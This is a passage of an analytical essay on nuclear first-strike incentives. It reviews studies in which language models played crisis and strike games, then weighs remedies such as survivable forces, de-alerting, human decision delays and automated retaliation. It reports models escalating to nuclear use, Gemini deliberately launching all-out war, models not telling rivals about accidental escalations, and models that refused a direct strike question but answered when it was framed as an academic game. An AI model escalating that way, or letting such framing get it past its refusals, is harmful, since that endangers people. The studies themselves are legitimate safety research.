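Payne considers the models' forecasts generally accurate, but the scores measure accuracy only roughly. Comprehensive sanctions score 30 and a full-scale conventional assault scores 80, so a model that forecast sanctions and faced an assault was still within 50 points. Threatening to destroy cities scores 850 and destroying them scores 1,000, so forecasting the threat when the attack came doesn't count as a severe underestimate. The direction of the errors may be more informative. Gemini tended to expect more aggression than it met, as a warning system prone to false alarms would, while GPT-5.2 tended to expect less, as a system that misses attacks would.

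Some of the worst forecasts came when a rival's behaviour changed. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, and the median of its highest move rose from 175 (deploying tactical nuclear weapons) to 900. In two of these games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of not following through on threats just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. In one of them, Gemini noted that the habit might hide preparations for a real strike but still forecast only a threat. A warning system that had learned a rival's habits in quiet years could fail in the same way. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

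### Did any model strike first out of fear?

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme move, but a random accident built into the game escalated it to all-out war. Gemini made the only deliberate choice to launch one, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. It wrote that "the window for preemptive action is closing" and that its rival's repeated warnings had been cover for final preparations.

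This was preemption, but the scenario had almost dictated it. According to the instructions, there was credible evidence that the rival might launch within hours, whoever struck first would probably survive, and failing to preempt meant certain destruction. In the strike threshold, these claims put the probability of attack close to 1 and made S far worse than W, so a model that accepted them should have struck. Claude played the same scenario but opened by returning its forces to their starting positions, because its intelligence had significant gaps, and went on to win the game. The two models gave the same warning very different weight, but neither result shows that modelling the rival's beliefs made attack more likely.

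The scoring also rewarded aggression. The side with the more extreme move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. An all-out attack on a rival that held back could therefore win outright. F was above V, so a model had a reason to attack even if it rated the risk of being attacked as zero.

None of the models chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 options. The mildest move they made was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. This matters for Powell's argument that a way to back down can stabilise a crisis, because it works only if a frightened side is willing to use it. But several scenarios included warnings that backing down would bring disaster, and giving ground also lost points.

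The accidents are closer to the misreading described in the previous section. A nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme, and only the side that made it knew this was unintended. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited models to consider telling their rival about them, but none did, and rivals took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Payne sees this as a well-known human error, explaining others' behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances. But the inference was often reasonable, because above a score of 200, Claude's moves went beyond what it had announced at least 60 per cent of the time, far more often than accidents could explain.

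Two of the games in which a model played itself had very different outcomes. When Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side did more than hint at nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence, because the scenarios were different and there was only one game of each, but it fits the earlier finding that players who reason only a few steps depend heavily on what they first assume about their rival.

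### Many questions and no live rival

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach and tested models on many single questions. It used 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. Models advised a named state on what to do, and in the escalation scenarios they picked one of five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Varying the countries and the wording produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 and four Chinese models. The first three also have successors now.

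In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, while nuclear threats made up 8 to 22 per cent of answers. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because states have different doctrines and some of the variation may be appropriate.

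These results look hard to reconcile with Payne's, which include tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. Part of the difference comes from how Payne counted. He included any game in which a side made a move scoring 450 or more, and two of the moves in that range are threats. Of the models' roughly 650 moves, 28 scored at least 450 and came before the last turn, and the last turns could add at most 42. So between about 4 and 11 per cent of moves were in that range, which is more than 2 per cent but far below 95. The live rival, the scoring and the stories could all account for the rest.

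The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. This is probably partly because the settings allowed some randomness and the order of the options changed each time. Even so, the inconsistency suggests a limit on how well one system could model another. If B relied on a program like these, A could have an exact copy and still fail to predict what B's program would report on a given day.

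In the first of two earlier studies, both from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models run invented nations in simulated conflicts. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. The models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. In the second study, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and could not properly account for differences between opponents. Jensen and colleagues describe the results more cautiously, saying that the models could be more aggressive and that their responses changed with the scenario.

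### Attack or do nothing

A simpler experiment comes closer to the strike game. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), models chose each round between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as any of them attacked. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played 20 games of each version against copies of themselves. In the basic version, each model received only the rules and its own past moves and reasoning, not the length of the game.

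| Version | Wars in 80 games | One attacker | More than one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sides, unknown length | 52 | 25 | 27 |
| Three sides, unknown length | 65 | 14 | 51 |
| Two sides, known to last ten rounds | 80 | 28 | 52 |
| Two sides, unknown length, public messages | 34 | 27 | 7 |

The models learned only the order of the payoffs. From best to worst, the outcomes were attacking a peaceful rival, a round of peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. If many more rounds were expected, continued peace could still be worth more than a successful attack. When the game had a known limit of ten rounds, attack was clearly best in the last one. That left no reason to hold back in the ninth, and so on back to the first, and all 80 games ended in war.

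In the other versions, a model might attack out of greed or fear, depending on how long it thought the game would last. Chupilkin sorted the models' private explanations for the basic version and found that 28 per cent were about precaution or preemption and 51 per cent about maintaining cooperation. GPT-5 argued that attacking guaranteed it would avoid the worst payoff, as Schelling's householder might have reasoned.

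Chupilkin credits messages with reducing war through signalling and reciprocity, but models could read each other's messages only from the second round on. In the version with messages, 33 of the 34 wars began in the first round, as did 51 of the 52 in the basic version, so most of the reduction happened before any messages could be read. The prospect of communication may have reduced the models' fear of each other, or the mention of messages may have acted as a cue to cooperate. The first explanation has some support because only wars with two attackers became rarer. If mutual fear was driving both sides to attack at once, a promise of communication might prevent those wars but not the one-sided ones.

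The choice of model mattered at least as much. Across all versions, GPT-5 went to war in 96 per cent of its games and Sonnet in about a third. Sonnet had no wars in the basic version or the one with messages.

### How many steps models can reason

The theory of global games depends on long chains of reasoning about what the other side thinks. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, designed games in which each extra step of reasoning leads to a different move. In one, two players each pick a number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points, plus a bonus of 24 if their number is exactly two below the other player's. A player that expects its rival to pick 70 should pick 68, one that expects 68 should pick 66, and ten steps lead to 50.

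Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6) played four such games against opponents that reasoned to different depths. When the prompt described the opponent's depth, the models could follow the chain of reasoning accurately for up to ten steps, far more than people usually manage. Their accuracy fell sharply when they had to work out the depth from 30 of the opponent's past moves.

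Ten steps are not enough to force a strike in the running example, where A needs 34. But an ordinary program could do that arithmetic, so the drop in accuracy probably matters more. Nobody would give A's software a description of how B's software reasons, so it would have to infer this from what B did, a task the models did poorly on.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that models of the Qwen 2.5 family hardly reason step by step. Each seemed to have a fixed depth of reasoning that depended on its size, and none revised its beliefs about the other players during a repeated game. They did not turn selfish even in a known final round. Chupilkin's more capable models did the reverse, and some explicitly reasoned backward from round ten. Teo's result may therefore apply mainly to an older family of fairly small models.

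### Keeping track of who knows what

Deep reasoning helps a system only if it starts from the right facts about what its rival knows. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues tested this with a word game in *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026). Two copies of a model each get a profession and must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Two of the words each suit one of the professions, a third is loosely connected with both, and the fourth is a common word unrelated to either.

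If both players know both professions, they should choose the word connected with both. If only the first player knows both, they should choose the second player's word, because the second player doesn't know the first player's profession. If each knows only its own, they should choose the common word. The players always know who knows what, so the researchers can change what one player knows about the other without changing the rest of the game.

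Fourteen models played 1,260 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected match almost every time in the first two versions, but struggled in the third unless prompted to consider the other player's knowledge. Most of the other models succeeded only 20 to 30 per cent of the time when one player had more information than the other. They often treated their private information as shared. A warning system with this fault might assume that B could see A's peaceful intentions and then interpret any precaution by B as hostile.

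Most of the 14 were small models that anyone can download, so their failures are weak evidence about the best systems. Knowing more about the other player doesn't always change how a model behaves. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), telling models about the other player changed whom they thought they were playing with but had little effect on how well they coordinated.

### Corrupted messages

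A crisis may also involve false reports. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had groups of models play the stag hunt, a game in which cooperation brings the highest payoff if enough players join in. The players chose in turn and could see what earlier players had reported. A program secretly reversed some players' choices, both in the public record and in the outcome. The seven models included GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2.5.

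Groups of five needed three cooperators to succeed. With one player's choices reversed, they succeeded 97 per cent of the time, the same rate the original choices would have produced. With four players' choices reversed, they succeeded 12 per cent of the time, whereas the original choices would have succeeded 78 per cent of the time. The false reports made the other players somewhat less cooperative, but the reversals themselves directly caused most of the drop in success.

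If an experimenter counts only the wars in a crisis simulation, an accident such as those that happened to GPT-5.2 looks like a decision to attack. The experiment is weaker evidence of how a warning system would handle deception, because nobody told the players that reports might be false. A system that allowed for false reports could give each one less weight, but it would risk ignoring a true one.

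### No direct test of the global-games result

No published experiment seems to have had language models play a global game with slightly different private readings of the payoffs. The closest is *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), which simulates the run on Silicon Valley Bank. A bank run resembles the strike game because depositors who would rather leave their money in the bank may withdraw it for fear that others will. Morris and Shin's theory implies that over 99 per cent would withdraw in this case. In the simulation, 81 per cent of uninsured depositors withdrew, compared with 35 per cent of insured depositors, who had much less reason to fear withdrawals by others.

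Fear of what others will do therefore seems to affect language models roughly as theory suggests. But news in the simulation spread gradually through a social network, so the simulation is a better test of contagion than of small private errors. It doesn't show whether a model that was sure its rival preferred peace would attack because it was unsure what the rival had seen.

### From games to warning systems

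One objection is that the stories push models towards drama, and wording can change their answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a different nuclear scenario, keeping the events the same and varying only the language. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, as Jensen and colleagues report. Several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a strike, but all nine took part when Touchent presented it as a move in an academic game. They may have behaved differently because nothing real was at stake.

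Alarming words don't always have much effect. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was possible. This clearly raised the share of nuclear recommendations for only three of the eight models, and by no more than about 8 percentage points. A full story with a deadline, an unpredictable enemy leader and a warning of certain destruction might have a larger effect.

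A more basic problem is that a language model playing a president does a different job from a missile-warning system. A warning program has no territory to win or reputation to protect. Its value depends on how many attacks it detects and how many false alarms it raises, and none of these experiments measured either. The results are more relevant to software that combines intelligence reports and drafts assessments, like the chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo.

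The experiments also don't isolate the effect of higher-order beliefs. Payne's models assessed how well their rivals could predict them, but Payne did not vary the information the rivals had, and the models forecast a single move instead of giving a probability of attack. Chupilkin did not ask for a forecast. If a model attacks in either experiment, it is hard to tell whether it was trying to pre-empt a strike driven by the rival's fear or simply trying to win.

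### An experiment that would isolate the loop

An experiment to test whether mutual modelling itself causes attacks would have to vary only the information each system has about the other's estimate. It could use the running example, with h, the gain from striking a peaceful rival, set anywhere from −80 to 20. Two systems would each choose once between waiting and striking. Each would get its own reading of h and be told that the other's reading is within one point of it.

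The researchers would then compare games in which both readings are −20, and others in which both are −40. The readings are common knowledge only in the third row.

| What the systems know | Theory's prediction at −20 | Theory's prediction at −40 |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows only its own reading | Both strike | Both wait |
| A also learns B's reading, but B doesn't know this | Both strike | Both wait |
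| An announcement tells both sides both readings | Both strike or both wait | Both strike or both wait |

The announcement adds almost nothing to what either side knows about the payoffs, because A could already place B's reading between −21 and −19. If it greatly reduced strikes at −20, the likely reason would be that each side now knew what the other knew. Including games at −40 helps rule out the simpler explanation that an announcement only makes models friendlier. If that were so, an announcement should never increase strikes, whereas in theory it could at −40, where attack becomes possible again.

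A model that can reason for only ten steps would not reach the predicted answer at −20. The researchers could repeat the first version with readings up to ten points apart, where four steps are enough to make striking the only sensible choice. More strikes in the repeat would suggest that the model reasons step by step but runs out of steps. The researchers should also include games against a simple program that strikes with a known probability. A model with a reading of −20 should wait if that probability is 30 per cent and strike if it is 40. If it doesn't, its problem is in handling the payoffs rather than the rival's beliefs.

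Before choosing, each system would estimate how likely its rival is to strike and predict the rival's estimate of it. The researchers could check that prediction against the rival's answer. In half the games they should ask for no estimates, because the questions may prompt a model to reason about its rival. They should also treat unreadable answers as missing. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), which describes bank-run games between language models, counts an unreadable probability as zero. In a warning experiment, this would record an unreadable answer as certainty that the rival won't strike.

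Such an experiment would need many more games than most experiments so far have used. Reliably distinguishing a 50 per cent strike rate from a 40 per cent one takes about 390 independent games per version, and Chupilkin had 20 per model. Running every version in both neutral and military language would show how much the military framing affected the result.

A similar comparison could test for the double counting that drives a belief spiral. A's system would receive a log in which B raises its alert. In half the runs, the log would also show that B had just detected an alert by A, and A's estimate of the danger should then rise by less. If the estimate rose by the same amount in both cases, the system would be double counting. This test would work with any program that reports a probability of attack, including a real warning system.

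## Remedies that change the payoffs or the time to decide

Governments can make a first strike less likely by changing what a leader stands to lose when warning software reports danger, without settling how that software reasons. Any such remedy must change at least one of the four payoffs (V for peace, F for striking first, W for simultaneous attack and S for being struck first) or the time available for the decision. Changing V is mostly a matter for diplomacy, so military proposals concentrate on the other three payoffs and the decision time. Several of these proposals improve one factor but worsen another.

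### Forces that survive an attack

A state whose missiles can survive a first strike loses less by waiting. If better-protected forces raise S in the running example from −100 to −70, W−S falls from 40 to 10, and the strike threshold rises from 1/3 to 20/30, or 2/3. V−F is now larger than W−S, so small private errors favour peace instead of war. In the mutual-fear model, each side's reaction to the other weakens from 0.6 to 0.3, and the share of sides that strike falls from 50 per cent to 0.2/0.7, or about 29 per cent.

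Protected forces also make a first strike worse for the attacker, because the forces that survive can retaliate. If this lowers F from −20 to −40 for both sides, the threshold rises further, to 4/5. The table gives these cases and two others, discussed below. V is 0 throughout, the payoffs are again invented, and the last column assumes that a change in F changes every side's hostility by the same amount.

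| Change to both sides' forces | F | W | S | Strike threshold | Is peace sustainable with private error? | Share that strikes in the mutual-fear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −20 | −60 | −100 | 33% | No | 50% |
| Being struck first does less harm | −20 | −60 | −70 | 67% | Yes | 29% |
| Retaliation also hurts the attacker more | −40 | −60 | −70 | 80% | Yes | 0% |
| Missile defences | −10 | −60 | −95 | 22% | No | 55% |
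| Better tracking of hidden missiles | −30 | −60 | −100 | 43% | No | 33% |

The share in the third row is zero because no side would now gain by attacking a peaceful rival, so the spiral cannot start.

The classic case for protected forces is *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, by the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958). Wohlstetter argued that deterring an attack required the ability to strike back after suffering one, which even a large arsenal might not provide. He rejected the common belief that nuclear weapons on both sides were enough to prevent war. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten American bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers were in ten separate, heavily protected shelters, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it.

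If two powers could each destroy the other's retaliatory forces, Wohlstetter argued, they would be like gunfighters in a Western. Neither could reasonably hope to survive without striking first, so delay would be extremely risky. Protecting those forces removes that pressure and gives both sides more reason to guard against accidents, since neither has to fire in a hurry. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, likewise thought a force that could survive a first strike would help against accidental attacks, preemption and false alarms.

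Some weapons have the opposite effect. Wohlstetter warned that missiles based close to an enemy might be very capable of attacking but unable to survive an attack. The enemy would see a force useful mainly for striking first. Such missiles lower the enemy's S but barely lower its F.

Other measures can raise S but may also raise F. Chassang and Padro i Miquel examine outside peacekeepers who arrive only after a war has begun. Under common knowledge, promising to send them makes peace harder to sustain, because it gives a potential attacker less to fear from war. With private error, the promise can help if it does more for the victim of a surprise attack than for the attacker. Peacekeepers could not arrive in time for a nuclear exchange, but civil defence raises a similar problem. Shelters would protect a state's people from an attack, but also from retaliation if the state attacked first.

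Missile defences are more worrying, because a system that could not stop a full first strike might still stop the few missiles the victim had left after one. It would therefore help the attacker more than the victim. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide defences would generally erode stability if either superpower deployed them in competition with the other's offensive forces.

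### Measuring the incentive to strike first

Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, tried to measure how well a pair of arsenals met Wohlstetter's test. They defined first-strike stability as the condition in which neither superpower sees the other as motivated to strike first in a crisis. To assess it, they compared what a superpower would lose by striking first with what it could lose by waiting and risking an enemy strike.

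Canavan (1997), in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, a note from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, sets out a version of the calculation in full. Each side has M missiles with m warheads each. The attacker aims a fraction a of its warheads at the other side's missiles and the rest at cities, industry and other targets of value. If a missile has a chance u of surviving each warhead aimed at it, the numbers of warheads that reach those other targets are

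**N₁ = (1−a)mM** in the first strike, and

**N₂ = mM × u^(am)** in the retaliation.

Let T be roughly the number of such targets on each side. The costs of striking first and of being struck first are then

**C₁ = [1 − e^(−N₂/T) + L·e^(−N₁/T)] / (1+L)**

**C₂ = [1 − e^(−N₁/T) + L·e^(−N₂/T)] / (1+L)**

and the stability index is **C₁/C₂**. The first part of each cost is the damage a side suffers, which rises more slowly as more warheads land. The second part is its failure to damage the rival, and L is how much it cares about that. An index well below 1 means that striking first is much cheaper than being struck.

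In this example, each side has 1,000 missiles and 1,000 other targets, and a missile has a 40 per cent chance of surviving each warhead. The attacker divides its warheads roughly as Canavan found would suit it best.

| Warheads per missile | Share aimed at missiles | Warheads on other targets, first strike | Warheads on other targets, retaliation | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 900 | 438 | 0.6 |
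| 1 | 25% | 750 | 795 | 1.0 |

If each missile carries only one warhead, an attacker gains almost nothing by striking first, because it has to use at least one missile for every missile it destroys. With three warheads per missile, it can use two warheads against each enemy missile and still have many warheads left.

The index is closely related to Ellsberg's critical risk, (V−F)/(V−S), which also divides a side's loss from striking first by its loss from being struck. If L is 0, an index of 0.6 therefore means that a side should strike only if it puts the chance of attack above 60 per cent. Like Ellsberg's formula, the index leaves out W, so it can mislead if striking is much less effective against a rival that is already about to fire. It also omits how likely either side thinks an attack is.

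Cutting the number of missiles is a less reliable remedy than changing their type. Kent and colleagues found that reducing the two arsenals would do little for stability and might make it worse, because the kinds of weapons and how they were based mattered more than the totals. Canavan's results favour cuts more, since the index for three-warhead missiles rises almost to that for single-warhead ones when each side has only 100 missiles. But this depends on what the attacker wants. With the 55 per cent of warheads that Canavan's attacker would then aim at missiles, the formula gives about 0.9 if L is 1 but only 0.5 if L is 0, so the cuts would not be very reassuring to a frightened government that mainly wants to limit the damage to itself.

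### If AI can find the hidden missiles

Submarines and truck-mounted missiles are protected mainly by being hard to find, and the gain from them lasts only as long as that protection does. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how drones might follow mobile launchers, with software combining data from many sources fast enough to track them in near-real time. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines passing through. In Canavan's model, such tracking would lower u. As each warhead's chance of destroying a missile rises from 40 per cent towards certainty, the index for three-warhead missiles falls from about 1 to about 0.25.

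Finding submarines is still extremely difficult. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that seawater blocks radar and distorts sound, and that modern submarines are so quiet they sometimes collide. AI might pick out faint traces by combining sonar with magnetic measurements and satellite images of wakes, but states could respond with jamming, or with decoys that play recordings of submarines. Winter-Levy cited an assessment by Tom Stefanick that missile submarines would probably remain reliable for at least twenty years, though that could change if detection suddenly improved faster than the countermeasures. As a partial precedent, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to the 1980s.

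An attacker also has to find all of its opponent's submarines. Suppose B has ten and A has a 90 per cent chance of locating each, independently of the others. A then has only a 35 per cent chance of locating all ten. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so striking first would still be extremely risky for A.

It may not look that way to B, which has to expect to lose nine of the ten. So tracking that is too unreliable to tempt the attacker can still frighten the defender. The last row of the first table shows this case, where F has recovered only slightly, S is back at −100 and the threshold has fallen below 1/2. Even if A has no such tracking, B will think its own S is lower if it believes A has it. If A knows that B believes this, A has more reason to fear B.

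### Giving up launch on warning

A state that doubts its missiles would survive an attack may adopt a launch-on-warning policy. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that fear of faster, AI-driven conventional war could push states towards this policy, or towards giving lower-level commanders advance authority to launch.

In the running example, firing on a true warning gives A roughly the payoff from simultaneous attack, −60, instead of −100. Firing on a false warning turns peace into a first strike, lowering A's payoff by 20 and B's by 100. Suppose A and B each fire only if both a satellite and a radar report an attack. If errors are independent and occur at the rates used earlier, each state would receive a false double alarm about once in a million hours, so a mistaken war would begin about once every 57 years. A state that gives up launch on warning removes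 the risk from its own false alarms, whether or not its rival believes the promise.

How much a state gives up by not firing on warning depends on its forces. If S is −70, riding out a real attack leaves A only 10 points worse off than firing in time. Better submarines make firing on warning less tempting, but they may not be enough to make A wait. In the earlier tense case, the chance of attack after a satellite alarm was 91 per cent, still above the new threshold of 2/3. S would have to rise to about −62 before waiting became A's better choice. A settled policy of not firing on warning could still prevent a mistaken launch, provided leaders kept to it under pressure.

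Defenders of launch on warning can argue that the threat deters attack, because a rival can't expect to destroy the missiles on the ground. This is a fair argument for a state that has vulnerable silos and few other nuclear forces. If a state has nuclear-armed submarines at sea, a rival already faces retaliation from them, so the threat to launch on warning adds much less deterrence.

### Taking weapons off alert

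De-alerting makes a quick launch physically impossible, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles, so it does not rely on an easily broken promise not to launch quickly. If a launch takes hours to prepare, people have time to find out that an alarm is false. The longest of the false alarms from 1979 to 1995 described earlier took about half an hour to clear up.

De-alerting lowers the risk of accidental war but does less to discourage a deliberate attack. Wohlstetter worried about the opposite trade-off, in which greater alertness, dispersal and mobility discourage an attack but make accidental war more likely. He admired the US Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure as a way to reduce one danger without increasing the other. On a serious but ambiguous warning, bombers would take off to avoid being destroyed on the ground, then turn back unless they received an order to continue.

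The alternative was to send the bombers to their targets unless they were recalled. If 500 bombers took off on a false alarm and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing the recall, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that at least one would fly on and start a war. Over twenty such alarms, the chance would be about 63 per cent. Missiles in flight cannot turn back, so the only way to gain similar time is to delay the launch.

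The usual objection to de-alerting is that it makes the race to strike first begin earlier. In a crisis, each side might hurry to make its weapons ready, and whichever finished first could attack while the other's weapons were still in storage. Each side would also see the other's preparations and might take them as evidence of an attack.

Long preparation times are not enough to remove the advantage of moving first, even if the other side would notice and try to catch up. If A begins at noon, and B notices at one o'clock and works equally fast, A will still be ready an hour before B. An intercontinental missile takes only about half an hour to reach its target, so A's missiles could land before B is ready.

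De-alerting well-protected forces would probably make a crisis safer, but de-alerting vulnerable ones could make it worse, because their owner would lose more if the rival re-alerted first. The strike-threshold formula applies to re-alerting too. Suppose a side loses 5 by re-alerting alone, because of the expense and alarm it causes, and 10 if both re-alert. If it would lose 30 by staying off alert while its rival re-alerts, it should re-alert once it thinks there is a 5/(5+20), or 20 per cent, chance that the rival will. If it would lose only 12, the threshold rises to 5/(5+2), or 71 per cent. The larger loss describes a state that stores its warheads and missiles at a few known sites. The smaller one might describe a state that keeps enough submarines safely at sea, even if their missiles also take hours to prepare.

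### A human decision and an enforced delay

Requiring a person to make the launch decision prevents software from launching weapons by itself. It can also break a chain of machine reactions if the person has time to see that an alarming signal was a response to their own side's actions. A delay also helps because more evidence may arrive.

In the tense case, a satellite alarm means a 91 per cent chance of attack. If A fires at once, about 90 in every 1,000 alarms will lead to a mistaken launch. If A waits a few minutes for the radar and fires only if the radar also shows an attack, that falls to about 1 in 1,000.

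Yet waiting improves A's expected payoff only slightly, from about −56.3 to −54.9, because most of these alarms are real and the radar will occasionally miss an attack. If the delay made a launch against a real attack even 2 points less effective, A would do better to fire at once. The delay is worth about 11 points to the two states combined, because it prevents many mistaken wars, but most of that benefit goes to B. Each government, looking only at its own payoffs, will therefore allow less time than would be best for both.

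Neither rule accomplishes much if the person sees only the system's output. Suppose an officer has ten minutes to consider a screen that shows a 91 per cent chance of attack and nothing else. After ten minutes the best estimate is still 91 per cent, so the same launch happens ten minutes later. An officer who trusts software too much may not question the number at all. A delay is useful only if the officer has a second source of information that could contradict the system. The US command posts of 1980 were better placed because they received some sensor data directly.

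People who worry about machines escalating a conflict often point to the stock market. Schwartz and Horowitz (*Out of the Loop*, 2025) recall the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. US regulators later extended automatic halts to individual shares.

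The precedent supports the idea that a short pause can stop programs from reacting to each other. But an exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, and no authority can force two nuclear powers to pause together. If A pauses alone, B can still attack, so in the strike game A's pause is a decision to wait. Markets can also recover from a mistake, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, whereas nobody could fully undo the damage from even one nuclear weapon.

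A one-sided pause is more promising at an earlier stage, because either side could have ended the alert spiral described above on its own. A could set its software to recommend no more than one alert increase in a given number of hours unless a sensor had detected something besides B's alert. But a rival that learned the rule could use those hours to prepare an attack, so this too is safest for a state whose forces would survive one.

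### Automated retaliation

A state could try to lower its rival's F by arranging for retaliation to happen without its own leaders. If B believed that A's retaliation was certain even after a strike that killed A's leaders, B's payoff from striking first might fall from −20 to −50. B's strike threshold would then rise from 1/3 to 50/90, or 56 per cent. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need such a system, because newer weapons leave so little time to respond.

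The risk of an accidental launch depends on what triggers the system. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the Soviet Dead Hand checked for radiation, shock waves in the ground and changes in air pressure, which are signs that a weapon has already exploded. A reflection off a cloud could not have produced them. A system that launched on a warning, before any explosion, would have every weakness of the warning system and no officer like Petrov to judge that an alarm was false.

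Schwartz and Horowitz's survey tested reactions to a machine that fires on a warning. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign of NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other an AI system launches automatically. The table compares reactions to the two threats.

| Respondents | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons by accident |
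|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, with milder wording | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 members of parliament | No clear difference | 9 points lower | No clear difference |

The evidence that automation makes threats more credible comes from the public. The members of parliament put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether or not the threat was automated, but were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less sure of their estimates when facing a computer they could not bargain with, or thought that backing down would be easier to justify.

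The experiment shows why a government might be tempted to automate, but it doesn't show that automation would keep the peace. Respondents could defy Russia in Estonia or hold back, but they couldn't choose to destroy the Russian system before it fired. A state that believes a rival's machine may launch by mistake will estimate a higher chance of attack, and if it can't safely back down, it has a reason to strike first. Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend these systems and warn that automation could increase the risk of nuclear use.

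In the running example, the two sides lose a combined 120 points in every nuclear war, so automated retaliation helps them overall only if it prevents more deliberate attacks than it causes accidental ones. Nobody has data that could settle whether it does, but it is easier to say which states would be tempted to use it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the more confident states are that their forces could retaliate, the less likely they are to use AI in dangerous ways. If so, the states with the strongest motive to automate retaliation would be those that most fear losing their weapons in a first strike. These states already have low strike thresholds, and a false alarm from an automated system would do the most harm between rivals that both have this fear.

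## Remedies that let each side know what the other believes

Well-protected missiles let a state tolerate more fear of attack, while talking to its rival might reduce that fear. But talking is easy, even for a state that is planning an attack, so each side needs some reason to believe what the other says.

### How talk can reveal intentions

Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that a side can send without giving anything up or committing to anything. Such messages seem unlikely to help. An aggressive side wants its rival to stay unarmed as much as a peaceful side does, so both would probably claim to be peaceful.

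Baliga and Sjöström found a way around this problem in their 2004 model of an arms race, where each side knows its own cost of building new weapons but not its rival's. In the example below, a side gains 0.5 if it alone builds and loses 100 if only its rival does. The costs and shares are invented.

| Type of side | Share | Cost of building | Message it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | 5% | 0 | "Dove" |
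| Fairly tough | 15% | 5 | "Hawk" |
| Normal | 80% | 12 | "Dove" |

If the two sides don't talk, both build. Very tough sides build whatever the rival does. A fairly tough side therefore has at least a 5 per cent chance of falling behind if it holds back, so it expects to lose 5 by holding back and only about 4.5 by building. Once fairly tough sides build, a normal side that holds back has a 20 per cent chance of falling behind, so it also does better to build.

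If the two sides can talk before deciding whether to build weapons, two that both say "Hawk" can trust each other not to build, because only fairly tough sides say "Hawk" and they would rather not build against a rival that holds back. If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both build. If both say "Dove", normal sides hold back and very tough ones build. Talk raises the chance that neither side builds from zero to about 66 per cent.

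Each type has a reason to keep to its message. A very tough side says "Dove" to catch normal sides unarmed. A normal side also says "Dove" because "Hawk" would start an arms race with 85 per cent of rivals. A fairly tough side says "Hawk" because it cares most about knowing what its rival will do, and that message removes the uncertainty. It expects to lose 4.25 this way, compared with at least 4.6 if it says "Dove". Baliga and Sjöström prove that if the gain from being ahead is small enough, which also makes very tough sides rare, talk can reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

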